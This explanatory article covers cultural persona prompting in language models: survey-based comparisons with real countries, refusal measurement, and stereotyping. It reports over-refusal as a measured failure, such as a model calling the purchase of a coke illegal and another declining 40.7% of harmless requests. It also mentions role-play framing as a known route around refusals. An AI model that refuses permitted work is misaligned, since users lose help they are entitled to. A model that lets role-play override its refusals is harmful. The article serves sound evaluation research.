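# Cultural persona prompting and its effect on language model values and refusals

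## What is cultural persona prompting, and how are its effects measured?

Cultural persona prompting means telling a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer as a person from a given country, religion or culture. Researchers mostly study its effect by asking a model the same opinion survey questions with and without the persona, and comparing the answers with those of real people from the country. Some also check whether the persona changes which requests the model declines.

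In one question from the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire for comparing countries, respondents rate the importance of moderation (having few desires) from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). A researcher interested in Japan can put this question to a model in four ways.

| | No persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| **In English** | A: the question alone | B: "Reply from the perspective of a Japanese person", then the question |
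| **In Japanese** | C: the question alone, translated | D: the instruction and the question, both translated |

Prompt A gives the model's default answer. C and D use native-language prompting. Answers can vary from run to run, so researchers usually repeat each prompt and average the results. With those averages, B − A is the effect of the persona in English, C − A is the effect of the language alone, and D − C is the effect of the persona in Japanese. If D − C is much smaller than B − A, asking in Japanese probably already produces some of the persona's effect.

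None of these differences shows whether the answer became more Japanese, because that requires a comparison with the average answer of real Japanese respondents. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model's default answer is 3.0, the real average is 2.6, and the answer with the persona is 1.5. The persona moved the answer in the right direction but overshot, leaving it 1.1 points from the real average instead of 0.4.

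The persona instruction in the table follows *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), for which Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63 survey questions in 11 languages and collected 332,640 responses. They also used a version that asks for the perspective of "a human" without naming a country, which helps separate the effect of a culture from the effect of requesting any perspective at all. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) examines the language of the questions and the language of the persona description separately.

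Translation is a weakness in all such designs, because part of a measured language effect may come from asking a slightly different question in each language. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out that one survey item on "having casual sex" becomes sex with frequently changing partners in the German version and sex outside marriage in the Arabic version.

### Origins and uses

The method grew out of research on American politics. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the records of thousands of real survey participants into short first-person backstories ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, continue the text. Changing the backstory changes which answers are likely, because a language model assigns probabilities to the next word based on all the text before it. The researchers called the simulated respondents a "silicon sample".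 In one test, 2,873 human judges read four-word descriptions of Democrats and Republicans, some written by people and some by GPT-3. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human descriptions and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine models 1,498 questions from American polls and compared the answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group moved most models' answers only modestly closer to that group's, and the groups that the models represented badly by default were still badly represented.

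Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended this work from American groups to countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They asked an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from international surveys, first plainly, then with "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" added, and then in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Naming a country moved the model's answers closer to those of people in that country, though sometimes by relying on stereotypes. Translation alone did not reliably move the answers closer to those of the language's speakers.

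Much of the appeal of cultural persona prompting is still that simulated respondents cost far less than people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that *Out of One, Many* had over 1,300 citations by September 2025. It also found that agreement with human data depended on how the researcher set up the simulation, and that the best-performing set-ups mostly used little or no demographic information, which is awkward for a method built on demographics. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) instead build personas from people's survey answers about values, because they consider demographic traits only indirect proxies for those values.

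Product developers instead want to use personas to adapt a chatbot to its users. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, favour naming the country in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of a conversation. This is much cheaper than training a model for each country, and it does not depend on users switching language. Finally, a persona serves as a stress test, because if one added sentence reverses the values a model expresses, training has not fixed them very firmly.

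### Personas, users and predictions

Telling a model to be Japanese differs from telling it that the user is Japanese. The second prompt contains a stated user identity but gives the model no persona. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, used a four-way design close to the one above, but attached sentences such as "I am from India" to ten personal dilemmas and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice. The study then measured how far the advice was from Indian survey answers. This distance is harder to interpret than it would be for a persona, because a model playing an average Indian should answer as Indians do, while a good adviser to an Indian user might reasonably say something else.

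Many authors use "persona" both for an identity assigned to the model and for a description of the user. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), for example, call their user biographies personas in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*. Results for one kind of cue may not hold for another. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, and compared users who stated their identity with users who only wrote in a matching dialect. Stating a Black identity raised refusals, while dialect cues reduced them to nearly zero. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o3-mini responded less safely to illicit requests when the prompt gave an American user a non-White identity.

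The grammatical person of the prompt also matters. "You are a Japanese person" assigns the model a role, while "How would a Japanese person answer?" requests a prediction, which the model can give in its usual voice. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers and found both forms in use, along with an interview format in which the persona has already answered a question about its background. They then tested all three on five open models, using American groups defined by race and gender. The interview format, and names such as "Ms. Garcia" in place of group labels, produced less stereotyped text and survey answers closer to those of the real groups. Studies that use different formats are therefore not strictly comparable, even when they name the same country.

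The two forms also yield different data. A prediction can describe a whole population in one reply, such as 70% for one option and 30% for the other. A role-played respondent picks one option per call, so the researcher has to estimate the distribution from many calls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that the same model can succeed with the first method and fail with the second. A simulated country may therefore show too little variety even though the model can describe that variety correctly.

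### Where default answers and refusals come from

Developers first train a chat model to predict text, using a vast body of writing, much of it English. They then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also add written principles for judging the model's replies. For the model that Durmus and colleagues studied, the feedback came mainly from North Americans writing in English, and some of the principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

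This second round of training changes the default answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than models without it did, and that one of them, text-davinci-003, expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. Durmus and colleagues asked a model to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. It gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. These models date from 2022 and 2023, but they show that a default answer is a fairly fixed response that may not match the views of any country.

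Refusals come largely from the same training, which includes examples of requests to decline. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that models in the same family have similar refusal patterns across sizes and generations. They infer that this later training shapes refusals more than a model's architecture does. Researchers often describe a model's defaults collectively as a character, the Assistant persona, which a cultural persona may or may not displace.

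Developers have reason to want these defaults to hold, because a safety test before release is a poor guide to later behaviour if one line of role-play can change the outcome. Refusals are the more pressing case, since framing a forbidden request as role-play is a well-known way around them. But a model that could not take up a foreign point of view would write poor fiction and explain other countries badly. Santurkar and colleagues warn, though, that a model that adapts readily to its users' views could deepen polarization.

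### Counting refusals

A model can err by declining a harmless request (false refusal) or by giving real help with a request it should decline (harmful compliance). *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for false refusal with 250 safe questions worded like unsafe ones, and includes 200 unsafe questions for contrast. When asked where to buy a can of coke, the original Llama 2 chat model objected that the request was illegal. *XSTest* also records partial refusals, such as a reply that calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time there.

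The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it helps with. Across 21 open models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two rates (−0.032). Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless requests on one benchmark and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. A study that reports only that a persona raised the overall refusal rate therefore does not show that the model became safer.

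The easiest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm not able", but small differences in punctuation can distort the count. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked Llama 3.1 (8B) what action to take in matters such as housing for people with various mental health histories. It refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The original search pattern missed 20 of the North Korean refusals because they spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, so the uncorrected ratio was only 1.15.

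Personas also make refusals harder to measure. In the GPT-3.5 experiments of Li, Chen and Saphra, an opening biography of the user made stock phrases like "I'm sorry" rarer without making refusals rarer overall; the model more often changed the subject instead. Phrase matching alone would have shown a drop in refusals that did not happen. Studies of cultural personas presumably face the same problem, since a model speaking in character may well decline in character too.

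The alternative to phrase matching is a judge model, a second model that reads and labels each reply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared both methods with human labels. On replies where the human annotators agreed, a trained classifier matched their label 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. The classifier's agreement fell to 89.5% when replies that divided the annotators were included. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort replies from 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, into full, partial and no compliance. The labels depend on what a reply provides, regardless of whether it says it will comply or refuse, and they matched human labels in 95 of 100 test cases.

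Judge models are much less dependable at measuring harmful compliance than false refusals. When Al Hasan and Biswas ran two judge models over the same replies, the judges' false refusal rates correlated at 0.990 and their harmful compliance rates at only 0.356. For Llama 3.1 (8B), one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, mostly because they treated half-helpful replies with disclaimers differently. Disagreement between judges could easily exceed a small persona effect on harmful compliance.

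### Value surveys and country averages

Value surveys supply the human side of the comparison. The World Values Survey has run since 1981 and asks people in many countries about religion, family, work, politics and morals; its seventh wave dates from 2017 to 2022. The Values Survey Module grew out of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's analysis of surveys of employees at a large international company. It has 24 questions with five answer options each, and turns them into six scores. The score for power distance, which concerns relations between bosses and subordinates, is

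PDI = 35(m₇ − m₂) + 25(m₂₀ − m₂₃) + C,

where m₇ is a country's average answer to question 7, and so on, and C is a constant. A shift of one point in the average answer to question 7 moves the score by 35, and the choice of C complicates any distance between a model's score and a country's. To imitate the procedure, Luther and Brown generated 50 simulated respondents for each combination of model and country.

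Neither survey was designed for language models, and a model may decline to answer questions such as how often it feels nervous or tense. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn therefore opened most of their prompts with "I know you are an AI without personal preferences or experiences". A declined survey question is a missing answer rather than a safety decision, but dropping it can still skew a comparison if the model answers more often under some personas than others.

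Many studies compare the full spread of answers because a country's average can hide large differences. If half of a country answers 1 and half answers 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had answered 3. Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one spread into the other. Suppose everyone in a group picks the first of four ordered options. A model that always picks the second is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, on their measure of agreement, while a model that always picks the fourth is three steps away and scores 0. A measure that ignored the order of the options would give both models the same score.

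Even the full spread of survey answers describes a country, which is only a rough stand-in for a culture. Most countries contain several languages, religions and ethnic groups, and many cultures cross borders. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn call equating the two a "gross simplification" but do it anyway, as most of the field does, because the survey data are organised by country. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and screened them on family background, language and self-described identity as well as nationality. Estimates drawn from only some subgroups differed from those for the whole community. The participants' questionnaire profiles also only weakly predicted which values they put first in concrete situations, such as a family dispute. A persona could match the Japanese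 survey average perfectly and still give advice on such a dispute that few Japanese people would recognise.

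## How closely do a persona's answers match those of people in its country?

Naming a country in the prompt usually moves a model's answers closer to those of that country's people, but a large gap often remains, and for some countries the match gets worse. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) designed a test that several later studies build on. They asked five OpenAI models ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on topics such as happiness and respect for authority. Social scientists use these questions to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as tolerance of diversity), and the other runs from traditional to secular values.

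The researchers placed each model on the same map. Their first prompt described "an average human being", and their second described an average human being born and living in one of 107 countries and territories. They then measured the straight-line distance on the map between the model and the real country.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries that came closer |
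|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The share of countries that came closer is a poor guide to how well personas work. GPT-3 has one of the highest shares, but its average distance fell by only 12%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. The share also depends on how far a model's default answers are from each country's. GPT-4o's default answers were 0.20 from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's, so almost any change would move them further from Finland's, while most changes in roughly the right direction would move them closer to Jordan's.

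The Jordanian persona landed 0.36 from Jordan on the map, which is hard to attribute to chance. The Finnish persona landed 2.43 from Finland, much farther than the model did without a persona. Taiwan is a clearer failure, because the model was already far away without a persona (2.40) and the persona increased the distance to 3.94. The map reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so a persona can land near a country even if several of its answers don't match that country's.

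Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five open models, including Llama 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Naming the country reduced the distances for all five, though some countries were again far off. The researchers then used a program called DSPy to rewrite the persona instruction many times and keep the wording that brought simulated countries closest to real ones. On countries not used in that search, the best version of this method beat the handwritten prompt for four of the five models. This suggests that the models contain information about countries that a plain persona prompt does not fully bring out, though the new wording may work partly by correcting an error that a model makes for most countries.

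*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tests four more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey. In its tests, mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but still not always towards those of real people.

### Distances on Hofstede's scores

Luther and Brown measured distance on Hofstede's six scores instead. They added up the absolute differences between a simulated country's scores and the published ones, so a total of 60 means an average error of 10 points per score. The table shows three of their eight models, with arrows going from the distance without a persona to the distance with that country's persona.

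| Country | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 (405B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 → 98 | 87 → 83 | 181 → 131 |
| Japan | 252 → 98 | 255 → 253 | 144 → 174 |
| Iran | 154 → 126 | 202 → 203 | 68 → 136 |
| India | 168 → 81 | 187 → 128 | 79 → 162 |
| France | 153 → 209 | 205 → 159 | 82 → 189 |
| China | 258 → 180 | 237 → 181 | 145 → 170 |
| Total | 1,037 → 792 | 1,174 → 1,006 | 699 → 962 |

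The total fell for all of the eight models except Llama 3.1. For DeepSeek V3.1 it fell by 24%. (Luther and Brown give 30.87% because they divide the reduction by the new total rather than the old one.) At face value, DeepSeek V3.1 represents Japan fairly well and, oddly, represents the United States less well when the prompt names it. When playing French people, all eight models gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of France.

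A persona's answers can be close to a country's real ones by coincidence, however. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, play average people from 20 countries. Averaged over the models, the simulated countries all scored close to a global average. India looked well matched only because its real scores are near that average. The researchers therefore divided each country's real distance from the average by the models' error for that country. A model that gave the global average for every country would get a ratio of 1. The United States scored 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries fell below 1, which means the global average would have matched those countries better than the personas did.

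All such distances have a more basic problem. Each Hofstede score includes a constant, the C in the power distance formula given earlier, which researchers choose to put their scores in a convenient range. The constants behind the published country scores are unknown, so absolute scores cannot be compared, as Bulté and Rigouts Terryn point out in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. Luther and Brown chose constants that centre their own models' scores on 50.

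This matters even when we compare the same model with and without a persona, although both sets of scores use the same constants. One example is DeepSeek V3.1 and the United States on two of the scores, masculinity (roughly, how much a society prizes achievement and success) and uncertainty avoidance (roughly, how much it prefers clear rules).

| | Real US score | Default | US persona |
|---|---|---|---|
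| Masculinity | 62 | 43 | 27 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 44 | 28 |

If we raise the masculinity constant by 35 points and the uncertainty avoidance constant by 18, the US persona matches both American scores almost exactly, while the model without a persona overshoots each by about 16 points. Over all six scores, the distance to the United States is then about 46 with the persona and 63 without it, compared with published distances of 98 and 52. The persona now appears to bring the model closer to the United States instead of moving it farther away, even though the model's answers are the same.

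### Comparing two personas with two countries

The constants cancel when we subtract one country's scores from another's, so they do not affect comparisons among nations, as *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) notes. The conditions of use for Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, the *Values Survey Module*, restrict it to comparing matched samples from two or more societies, meaning groups of people who are alike in everything but nationality.

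Asseri and Asseri applied this idea to JEV, a model that the company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option rather than writing text, which makes it cheap to use as a simulated respondent. They described 12 Saudi and 12 American respondents, matched on gender and age, and asked JEV the 24 survey questions in English and Arabic. They compared the difference between its Saudi and American personas with the difference between the two countries' published scores.

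| Score | Saudi Arabia minus US, Hofstede | Saudi minus American personas, JEV in English |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +36.8 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 |
| Masculinity | −2 | +9.6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +15.5 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43.2 |

Call the column of Hofstede differences h and the column of JEV differences d. The share of the real difference that the personas cover is

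s = d·h / |h|²,

where d·h means multiplying the two numbers in each row and adding up the products, and |h| is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squares. The discrepancy is

D = |d − h| / |h|.

If JEV reproduced Hofstede's differences exactly, s would be 100% and D would be 0. If its Saudi and American personas answered identically, s would be 0 and D would be 100%.

In English, JEV covered 87% of the reference difference, which sounds excellent, but its discrepancy was 62%, which does not. Two of the scores are enough to see how both can be true. Take only individualism and long-term orientation, so that h = (−66, 10) and d = (−73.6, −33). Then

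s = (73.6 × 66 − 33 × 10) / (66² + 10²) = 4,527.6 / 4,456 ≈ 102%,

D = √(7.6² + 43²) / √(66² + 10²) ≈ 43.7 / 66.8 ≈ 65%.

JEV gets individualism nearly right but reverses long-term orientation. The reversal barely affects the share, because long-term orientation makes up so little of the reference difference, but the discrepancy includes the whole 43-point error. Long-term orientation accounts for a little over half of the squared error across all six scores. Without that error, the discrepancy would still be about 42%.

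The reversal comes mainly from two questions. JEV's Saudi personas placed more importance on doing a service to a friend than its American personas did, and expressed more national pride. Hofstede's formula counts both towards short-term orientation. Luther and Brown found a similar effect with Indian and Chinese personas, whose strong national pride moved their long-term orientation scores away from the real ones.

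### How good is the human benchmark?

JEV's discrepancy of about 60% is similar to the discrepancy between two sets of human scores for Saudi Arabia. Asseri and Asseri also list a second set of Saudi scores, which Almutairi and colleagues published in 2021 using the 2013 version of the questionnaire. If we put these scores through the same formulas in place of JEV's, they cover 69% of Hofstede's Saudi–US difference, with a discrepancy of 59%. The comparison is rough because the two Saudi profiles may use different constants.

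Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) tested three scales of the 2013 questionnaire on people in 57 countries. The resulting country scores correlated only weakly with other scores for the same dimensions. Most published country scores come from older versions of the survey, so a model that answered the 2013 questions exactly as real people do might still fail to reproduce Hofstede's scores.

The second Saudi profile also helps show which of JEV's differences from the human data are errors. JEV's indulgence gap of −43 looks exaggerated next to Hofstede's −16, but the second profile gives −54, so we can't be sure it is. The reversed long-term orientation is more clearly an error, since the human differences are +10 and +1 and JEV's is −33.

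### Arabic questions and more detailed personas

When Asseri and Asseri asked in Arabic, the share fell to 62% while the discrepancy stayed at 60%. JEV's Saudi and American personas differed less from each other in Arabic, and both the correct and incorrect parts of the difference shrank. To find out why, the researchers tested every combination of languages for the questions and the surrounding instructions, which included the persona description. They used a prompt in the style of an ordinary chatbot, and the shares were somewhat higher with it.

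| Share of the reference difference | English questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|
| English persona description | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Arabic persona description | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Switching the questions to Arabic lowered the share by about 30 points on average, while switching the persona description lowered it by about 4, which is within the margin of error. Some of the drop comes from particular questions. In English, the Saudi personas agreed more strongly than the American ones that employees should never break an organisation's rules, by about half a point on the five-point scale, but in Arabic the gap almost disappeared. The audit used only one translation, so the cause could be Arabic itself or the way the translators worded these questions.

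Researchers often add details to personas to make simulated respondents more realistic, but in JEV this also weakened the national difference. In English, the share was 96% when the persona named only a country and 85% when it added gender and age. In Arabic, it fell from 81% to 57%. Age alone changed the scores about as much as nationality did.

### Does the format of the question matter more than the persona?

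*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that surveys of this kind are too sensitive to format to show which culture a model resembles. The researchers gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changed only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data. Researchers who use a single format could easily mistake an effect of that format for a cultural difference.

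Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries. On average, the simulated answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' real answers as those real answers were from one another. An automatically optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Even then, a country's real answers were typically closer to another country's real answers than to those of a model playing that country.

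This seems to contradict Eren and colleagues, who used the same optimisation software and found that personas brought models closer to most countries. I think the results conflict mostly because the two studies measure different things.

Eren and colleagues merge ten answers into two coordinates, so errors on individual questions can cancel out, whereas Khan and colleagues compare 180 answers one by one. Khan and colleagues' comparison may be too harsh. A model that always picks the same one of four options can only score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, while a country's average can fall anywhere in between. If the average is 0.5, even the closest option is 0.17 away, which is more than the typical difference between countries.

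Forcing a choice can create differences as well. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues compared forced and free answers in *Political compass or spinning arrow?* (2024). According to Asseri and Asseri's summary, the option a model picks when forced can differ from its free answer, and can change with small variations of the prompt. Khan and colleagues give an example that involves no persona. When GPT-4o had to say whose lives it would rather save, it ranked nationalities, but once the researchers added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison.

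Asseri and Asseri repeated the JEV audit with eight versions of the request, which partly tests these objections. Reversing the order of the options changed the English share from 107% to 100% and the Arabic share from 69% to 72%. Across all eight versions, the share ranged from 87% to 107% in English and from 42% to 72% in Arabic, and the discrepancy ranged from 58% to 74%. The Arabic share was lowest when the request described the respondent in the third person and asked which answer they would choose. The overall direction of the Saudi–American difference was the same in every version, and the error on long-term orientation always remained.

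One likely reason for this stability is that the audit subtracts one persona's answers from another's. A format that favours the first option will tend to shift the Saudi and American personas the same way, so much of the effect will cancel. Format is therefore a more serious problem for claims about how close a persona is to its country, or how large a difference is, than for claims about the direction of a difference. But JEV is a single, unusual model, and all eight designs gave it a fixed list of answers, so they cannot show whether its personas would differ in the same way in free text, which JEV cannot write.

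### Can a persona supply missing knowledge?

Questions about customs have correct answers, which makes it easier to test whether a persona adds knowledge. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) worked with native speakers to write 296 questions about the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. Eight models answered the questions as multiple choice, with and without personas such as a professor or a widowed woman from the Nigerian states of Imo or Ebonyi.

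The personas did not consistently improve accuracy. They raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8B) by an average of 10.4 percentage points, lowered that of AfriqueQwen 14B, a model with Africa-specific training, by five to six points, and made no significant difference to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Llama improved with every persona, and improved most with the professor, so the researchers suspect that the personas merely prompted it to answer more carefully. Accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points between the Imo and Ebonyi personas, but this is little evidence about regional knowledge because the correct option was the same for both states.

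The models did far worse when they had to explain a custom in their own words. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the correct option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%. A single native speaker graded the explanations. The researchers did not test personas on this part, so the study does not directly show that a persona fails to improve explanations, but it probably would not help much, since naming a culture adds no facts about it to the prompt. The gap also matters for value surveys, which are nearly always multiple choice, because a model may recognise which option sounds Saudi without being able to explain why a Saudi respondent would choose it.

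## Does a national persona reproduce real variation or stereotypes?

National personas reproduce some real differences between countries, but they lose much of the disagreement within each country. If a model gives every Saudi persona the answer that sounds most Saudi, the simulated average may be close to the real one, but the simulated answers won't show how much real Saudis disagree.

A simulation can distort variation in three ways. As an invented example, suppose that people in two countries answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5.

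| | Average, country A | Average, country B | Standard deviation within each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Too little difference between countries | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Too much difference between countries | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Too little disagreement within countries | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Caricature means too much difference between countries. Flattening can mean either too little difference between countries or too little disagreement within them. A stereotype, in the everyday sense of a generalisation applied to every member of a group, would appear in the data as caricature combined with flattening within countries, with the countries too far apart and the people in each too alike.

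### Measuring the differences between countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, compare how much countries differ in a simulation with how much they differ in reality. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions, giving every country equal weight. They then measure how far each country is from this common distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

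JS(p, r) = H(m) − [H(p) + H(r)] / 2,

where p and r are the two distributions, m is the distribution halfway between them, and H is entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap at all. Averaging it over all countries and questions gives the cultural divergence, CD, and the final measure is

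CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the human answers.

A result below 100% means flattening between countries, and a result above 100% means caricature.

The researchers simulated 300 respondents per country with four open models. They used six World Values Survey questions for six countries, including Argentina and Kenya, and a 50-item personality test for three countries. The simplest prompt named only the country. The most detailed prompt added about thirty facts, including the respondent's job, religion, political leaning and hobbies.

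| Model | Values, country only | Values, detailed | Personality, country only | Personality, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 289% | 16% | 389% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 461% | 28% | 384% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 439% | 27% | 501% | 31% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 184% | 14% | 265% | 59% |

Naming only the country produced 184–501% of the human divergence, while the detailed personas produced 14–59%. An intermediate method produced 44–99%. It assigned short character sketches to a country and expanded them into profiles.

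The detailed personas often scored best on the usual accuracy metrics. With Qwen3.5 (27B) on the values questions, for example, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and real answers fell from 0.247 when the prompt gave only the country to 0.085 with the detailed personas. By that metric, the detailed personas were the most accurate in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, but they flattened differences between countries the most in all eight.

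A researcher who picks the simulation method with the lowest error could lose the national differences without noticing, because real countries differ so little on this scale. Their average divergence from the common distribution is about 0.022 for the values questions and 0.005 for the personality test. When Chae and colleagues replaced every country's real answers with the common distribution, which removes all national differences, the resulting error was only 9.3% of the typical simulation's error on the values questions and 2.3% on the personality test.

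The new measure ignores the direction of differences between countries. If a simulation swapped the answers of Kenya and Germany, the score would stay the same, but the discrepancy that Asseri and Asseri calculated for JEV would reflect the error.

The detailed personas also scored low partly because of how the researchers built them. They drew the personal details from one fixed list for every country, so the simulated Kenyans and Germans had roughly the same mix of religions, incomes and political views. Only the country's name distinguished them, and it was one of about thirty facts. Personas with a realistic national mix might preserve more of the difference between countries. Chae and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They also tested only English prompts.

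### What does a score of 400% mean?

A score of 400% does not mean that the simulated countries' average views are four times as far apart as the real ones. For example, 80% of people in one country and 20% in another might answer yes to a yes-or-no question, making the common distribution 50/50. A model might then answer yes every time for the first country and no every time for the second.

For the real people, the distribution halfway between 80/20 and 50/50 is 65/35, so

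JS = H(65/35) − [H(80/20) + H(50/50)] / 2 = 0.934 − (0.722 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.073.

For the model, the distribution halfway between 100/0 and 50/50 is 75/25, so

JS = H(75/25) − [H(100/0) + H(50/50)] / 2 = 0.811 − (0 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.311.

The second country gives the same values by symmetry, so CDP is 0.311 / 0.073, or about 426%. But the gap between the countries has grown by only two thirds, from 60 percentage points to 100.

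The score in this example reaches 426% partly because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. When Chae and colleagues increased every country's real deviation from the common distribution by half, the score rose to 231–254% rather than 150%. Squaring the increase in the gap in this example gives only about 278%, and the rest reflects the disappearance of the 20% minority in each country.

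On a longer scale, the score can rise even when the averages stay the same. Suppose that a quarter of people in country A answer 1, half answer 2 and a quarter answer 3, while people in country B answer 2, 3 and 4 in the same proportions. A model that always answers 2 for A and 3 for B gets both averages right, but its score is about 333%, entirely because it has removed the disagreement within each country.

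The country-only personas' answers were probably much too uniform within each country. All 300 simulated respondents from a country received the same prompt, so they could disagree only through randomness in the model's choice of answer. The high scores show that the simulated countries overlapped too little, but some of what looks like caricature may come from this uniformity.

### Unanimous personas

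Models do give answers this uniform. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, told four models, including GPT-4o, to answer as people of 193 nationalities. They asked some of these personas polling questions about other countries 100 times each and compared the answers with Pew and Gallup polls.

| Share with a favourable opinion | Real people | GPT-4o |
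|---|---|---|
| Poles, of the United States | 93% | 100% |
| Canadians, of the United States | 57% | 100% |
| Hungarians, of the United States | 44% | 100% |
| Americans, of Canada | 88% | 100% |
| Americans, of Mexico | 59% | 100% |
| Americans, of Iran | 15% | 0% |

The American persona ranked the ten countries in roughly the same order as real Americans, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 across the four models, but it exaggerated the differences between countries. Real Americans favour Mexico over Iran by 44 points, while GPT-4o's American persona favoured it by 100. GPT-4o's ten foreign personas barely differed in their views of the United States, and each viewed it favourably at least 99% of the time.

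A model that always gives the most likely answer for each country could erase some differences between countries and exaggerate others. If 57% of people in one country and 93% in another say yes, both figures become 100% and the difference disappears. If the figures are 44% and 57%, they become 0% and 100%, and a small difference becomes total opposition. Whether a study finds flattening or caricature may therefore depend on whether its questions split countries into opposing majorities. GPT-4o's Hungarian persona did not follow the majority answer, since it rated the United States highly while most Hungarians in the poll did not view the country favourably. The researchers attribute the high ratings of the United States to a general positivity bias in the models.

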